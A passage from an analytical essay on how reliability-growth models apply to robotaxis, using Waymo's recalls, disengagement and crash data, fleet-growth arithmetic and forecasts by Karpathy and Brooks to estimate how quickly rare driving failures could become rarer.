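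Suppose a fleet drives 100 vehicle-years and has accidents at 2, 10, 30, 60 and 90 vehicle-years. The gaps seem to lengthen, and the formula gives β = 0.62. But the 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 1.27, which includes no improvement (β = 1) and even some deterioration (β > 1). With 100 accidents, the interval would be about ±20% of the estimate. A developer therefore needs data on many failures to estimate precisely how quickly they are becoming rarer.

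Other growth curves make different assumptions about how many failures remain. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues apply three such curves from software engineering to disengagements, in which a test car's automated driving ended and a person took over. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's test cars in California had 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles, or one every 12,000 miles. Test cars from Zoox, a smaller developer, had 58 in about 98,000 miles, or one every 1,700 miles.

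In the Musa-Okumoto curve, one of the three, the failure rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, but the expected total number of failures grows without limit. In the Weibull curve, the total approaches a fixed limit, as if the software contained a finite stock of failures. Whether such a limit exists is close to the question that Koopman's heavy-tail argument raises. Two curves can fit the same two years of data and still give very different predictions for the next ten. Min and colleagues also propose a more flexible curve, because the technology may not improve along any standard one.

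### From once a year to once in 50 years

Suppose a fleet has one accident per vehicle-year from all its rare failures together, and the operator wants one in 50 vehicle-years. If the rate falls with the square root of accumulated driving, the total has to grow by a factor of 50², or 2,500. If that total grows 2.5-fold every year, this takes:

ln(2,500) / ln(2.5) ≈ 8.5 years

In the example with λ = 20, the fleet would go from 100 to 250,000 vehicle-years and have another 9,800 accidents on the way. The answer changes a great deal with the exponent:

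| Growth exponent α | Multiple of the accumulated driving | Years, if the total grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 460,000 | 14.2 |
| 0.4 | 17,700 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 680 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 4.3 |

Cumulative driverless mileage could plausibly grow 2.5-fold a year in the near future. At its recent pace, Waymo should have accumulated about 380 million driverless miles by the end of 2026. If its fleet then grew steadily from 4,500 cars to the 20,000 it reportedly plans to have by the end of 2027, it would add about 610 million miles, making the total 2.6 times as large.

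Eight more years of such growth are much harder to imagine. The fleet's total mileage would have to increase 2,500-fold, from 380 million miles to 950 billion. In the last year, the fleet would have to drive 570 billion miles, more than a sixth of what Americans drove in 2024, which would require over 11 million robotaxis. If the fleet stopped growing at 20,000 cars, reaching the same total would take about 950 years. The 8.5-year estimate therefore depends as much on commercial success as on engineering.

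Waymo's public record is of little help in choosing the exponent α. The eight recalls concern seven distinct problems, if the two freeway recalls count as one. Two of the seven had appeared by February 2024, when Waymo had driven just over 10 million driverless miles, and all seven had appeared by June 2026, at 271 million miles. Known problems rose 3.5-fold while miles rose 27-fold, which gives an α of about 0.6. With only seven problems, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.9. The calculation also counts new kinds of failure rather than how often each occurs.

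Waymo's injury record suggests almost no reliability growth. Between 7.1 million and 271 million miles, its injury-crash rate went from 80% below the human benchmark to 82% below, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 0.03. An exponent of 0.5 would have cut the rate to about a sixth of its earlier value. The comparison is rough because the benchmark and the cities served changed over that period.

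Other drivers cause most of these crashes, so the total is a poor measure of whether the software is still improving. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, in 12 someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 someone ran into a moving one. Even if Waymo eliminated every mistake behind the remaining six, the total would fall by only 8%. A growth model needs a count of the ADS's own failures, which operators have but rarely publish.

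### Growth models and frequent software changes

Duane's equipment improved through many small corrections to one design. Robotaxi software changes every few weeks, and a new release can alter how the car perceives and predicts everything around it.

The failure rate therefore moves in steps. Repairing the large scenario in the worked example cuts the total failure rate by a factor of six. On the square-root curve, the same cut would require 36 times the accumulated driving. If accumulated driving is growing 2.5-fold a year, it rises only about 19% during a ten-week repair. An operator that used the curve to predict when one known fault would disappear could be wrong by years.

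A new release can also raise the failure rate. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault after more than 100 million driverless miles, and no smooth curve fitted to the earlier data would have predicted it. A curve may still describe the average trend over dozens of releases reasonably well, provided that more releases lower the rate than raise it.

The model also assumes that conditions stay the same. They changed, for example, when freeway rides brought Waymo's cars into a kind of construction zone they had not had to handle on city streets. After such a change, the failure rate can rise even as the software gets better at everything it did before. To account for this, an operator can fit a separate curve to each type of road or group of cities, but each curve is then based on fewer failures.

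The accumulated total also gives a mile from 2022 the same weight as a mile from last week, however much the software has changed in between. Driving more miles does not by itself improve the software. If a fleet doubled while the number of engineers stayed the same, it might find failures faster than the engineers could correct them.

### Keeping up with a growing fleet

If a fleet doubles each year, its accident rate has to halve each year to keep the number of accidents constant. Accumulated driving also roughly doubles each year in such a fleet, so under the square-root curve the rate falls by a factor of only √2, or 29%.

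| Year | Vehicles | Rate that keeps accidents constant | Rate on the square-root curve | Accidents per year on that curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1,410 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 2,830 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 0.031 | 0.18 | 5,660 |

After five years the fleet has almost six times as many accidents, even though each car is almost six times as reliable. If the fleet grows in step with its accumulated driving, it expands from 1,000 vehicles to 2.5 million by the time the rate has fallen by a factor of 50, to one accident in 50 vehicle-years. Accidents rise from 1,000 a year to 50,000. Some or all of these could replace accidents that human drivers would have had, but residents would still see more robotaxi crashes every year.

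Waymo's recall filings give a rough history of its fleet size: 444 affected vehicles in the first, 1,212 by the end of 2024, 3,067 in November 2025 and 4,488 a year later. To keep the number of accidents constant while the fleet grew tenfold, Waymo would have had to cut its accident rate per vehicle by 90% in less than three years. The 46% growth in the latest year alone would have required a 32% cut. A fleet of 20,000 at the end of 2027 would require a further 78% cut in about 13 months.

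### Forecasts

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team until 2022, describes progress as a "march of nines". Going from 90% reliability to 99% adds a nine, as does going from 99% to 99.9%. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that every nine takes about the same work, and recalled that Tesla had added perhaps two or three in his five years there.

Reducing the accident probability from 1 in 200 encounters to 1 in 10,000 adds 1.7 nines. At a rate of two or three nines in five years, that would take three to four years. This estimate is probably optimistic for a robotaxi, since Tesla's software was then at an early stage and had a human supervisor.

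Karpathy's rule and the Duane model are consistent as long as driving grows exponentially. In the Duane model, each further nine requires 100 times as much driving when α is 0.5, so if driving grows 2.5-fold a year, every nine takes about five years. The two differ when a fleet stops growing. If nines come from engineering work, progress can continue at the same pace, but if they come from exposure to new failures, it nearly stops.

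Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, has long argued that people underestimate how long it takes to get from a convincing demonstration to a service that works everywhere. In January 2018, he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's current service is close enough to that description that 2032 now looks too late. Brooks has also stressed how much such services depend on remote staff, and the evidence available in 2026 supports him better on this point. The San Francisco blackout and the wrong answer to the Waymo in Austin both involved remote staff.

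Hogan gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. When he met his first police traffic break after moving to California, he had never heard of one and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. The Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past. If human drivers can handle a new situation sensibly the first time while software needs examples, the software's rare failures will take far longer to eliminate.

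Developers hope that larger models will acquire some of this common sense. Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that their models' errors in predicting traffic fell as a power law with the computing used in training. Such predictable improvement is encouraging, but under a power law each further gain of the same size takes more computing than the last. Lower average prediction error also need not mean fewer rare failures, and the software change behind the school-bus fault was a new prediction method.

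The other hope for closing such gaps is simulated driving. In February 2026 Waymo presented a model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that simulates drives through events its cars have almost never met, such as a tornado. Two months later one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Nobody outside the company knows whether its engineers had simulated any floods, so the incident is little evidence about whether the method works. A simulated flood helps only if the water looks and behaves like real water to the car's sensors. Someone also has to think of the situation or let the model find it.

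The square-root curve gives a rough estimate of how much time generated scenarios could save. If they made every new mile ten times as informative as the old ones, the fleet would need about 250 times its accumulated driving for a fifty-fold improvement, instead of 2,500 times. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would take six years instead of eight and a half.
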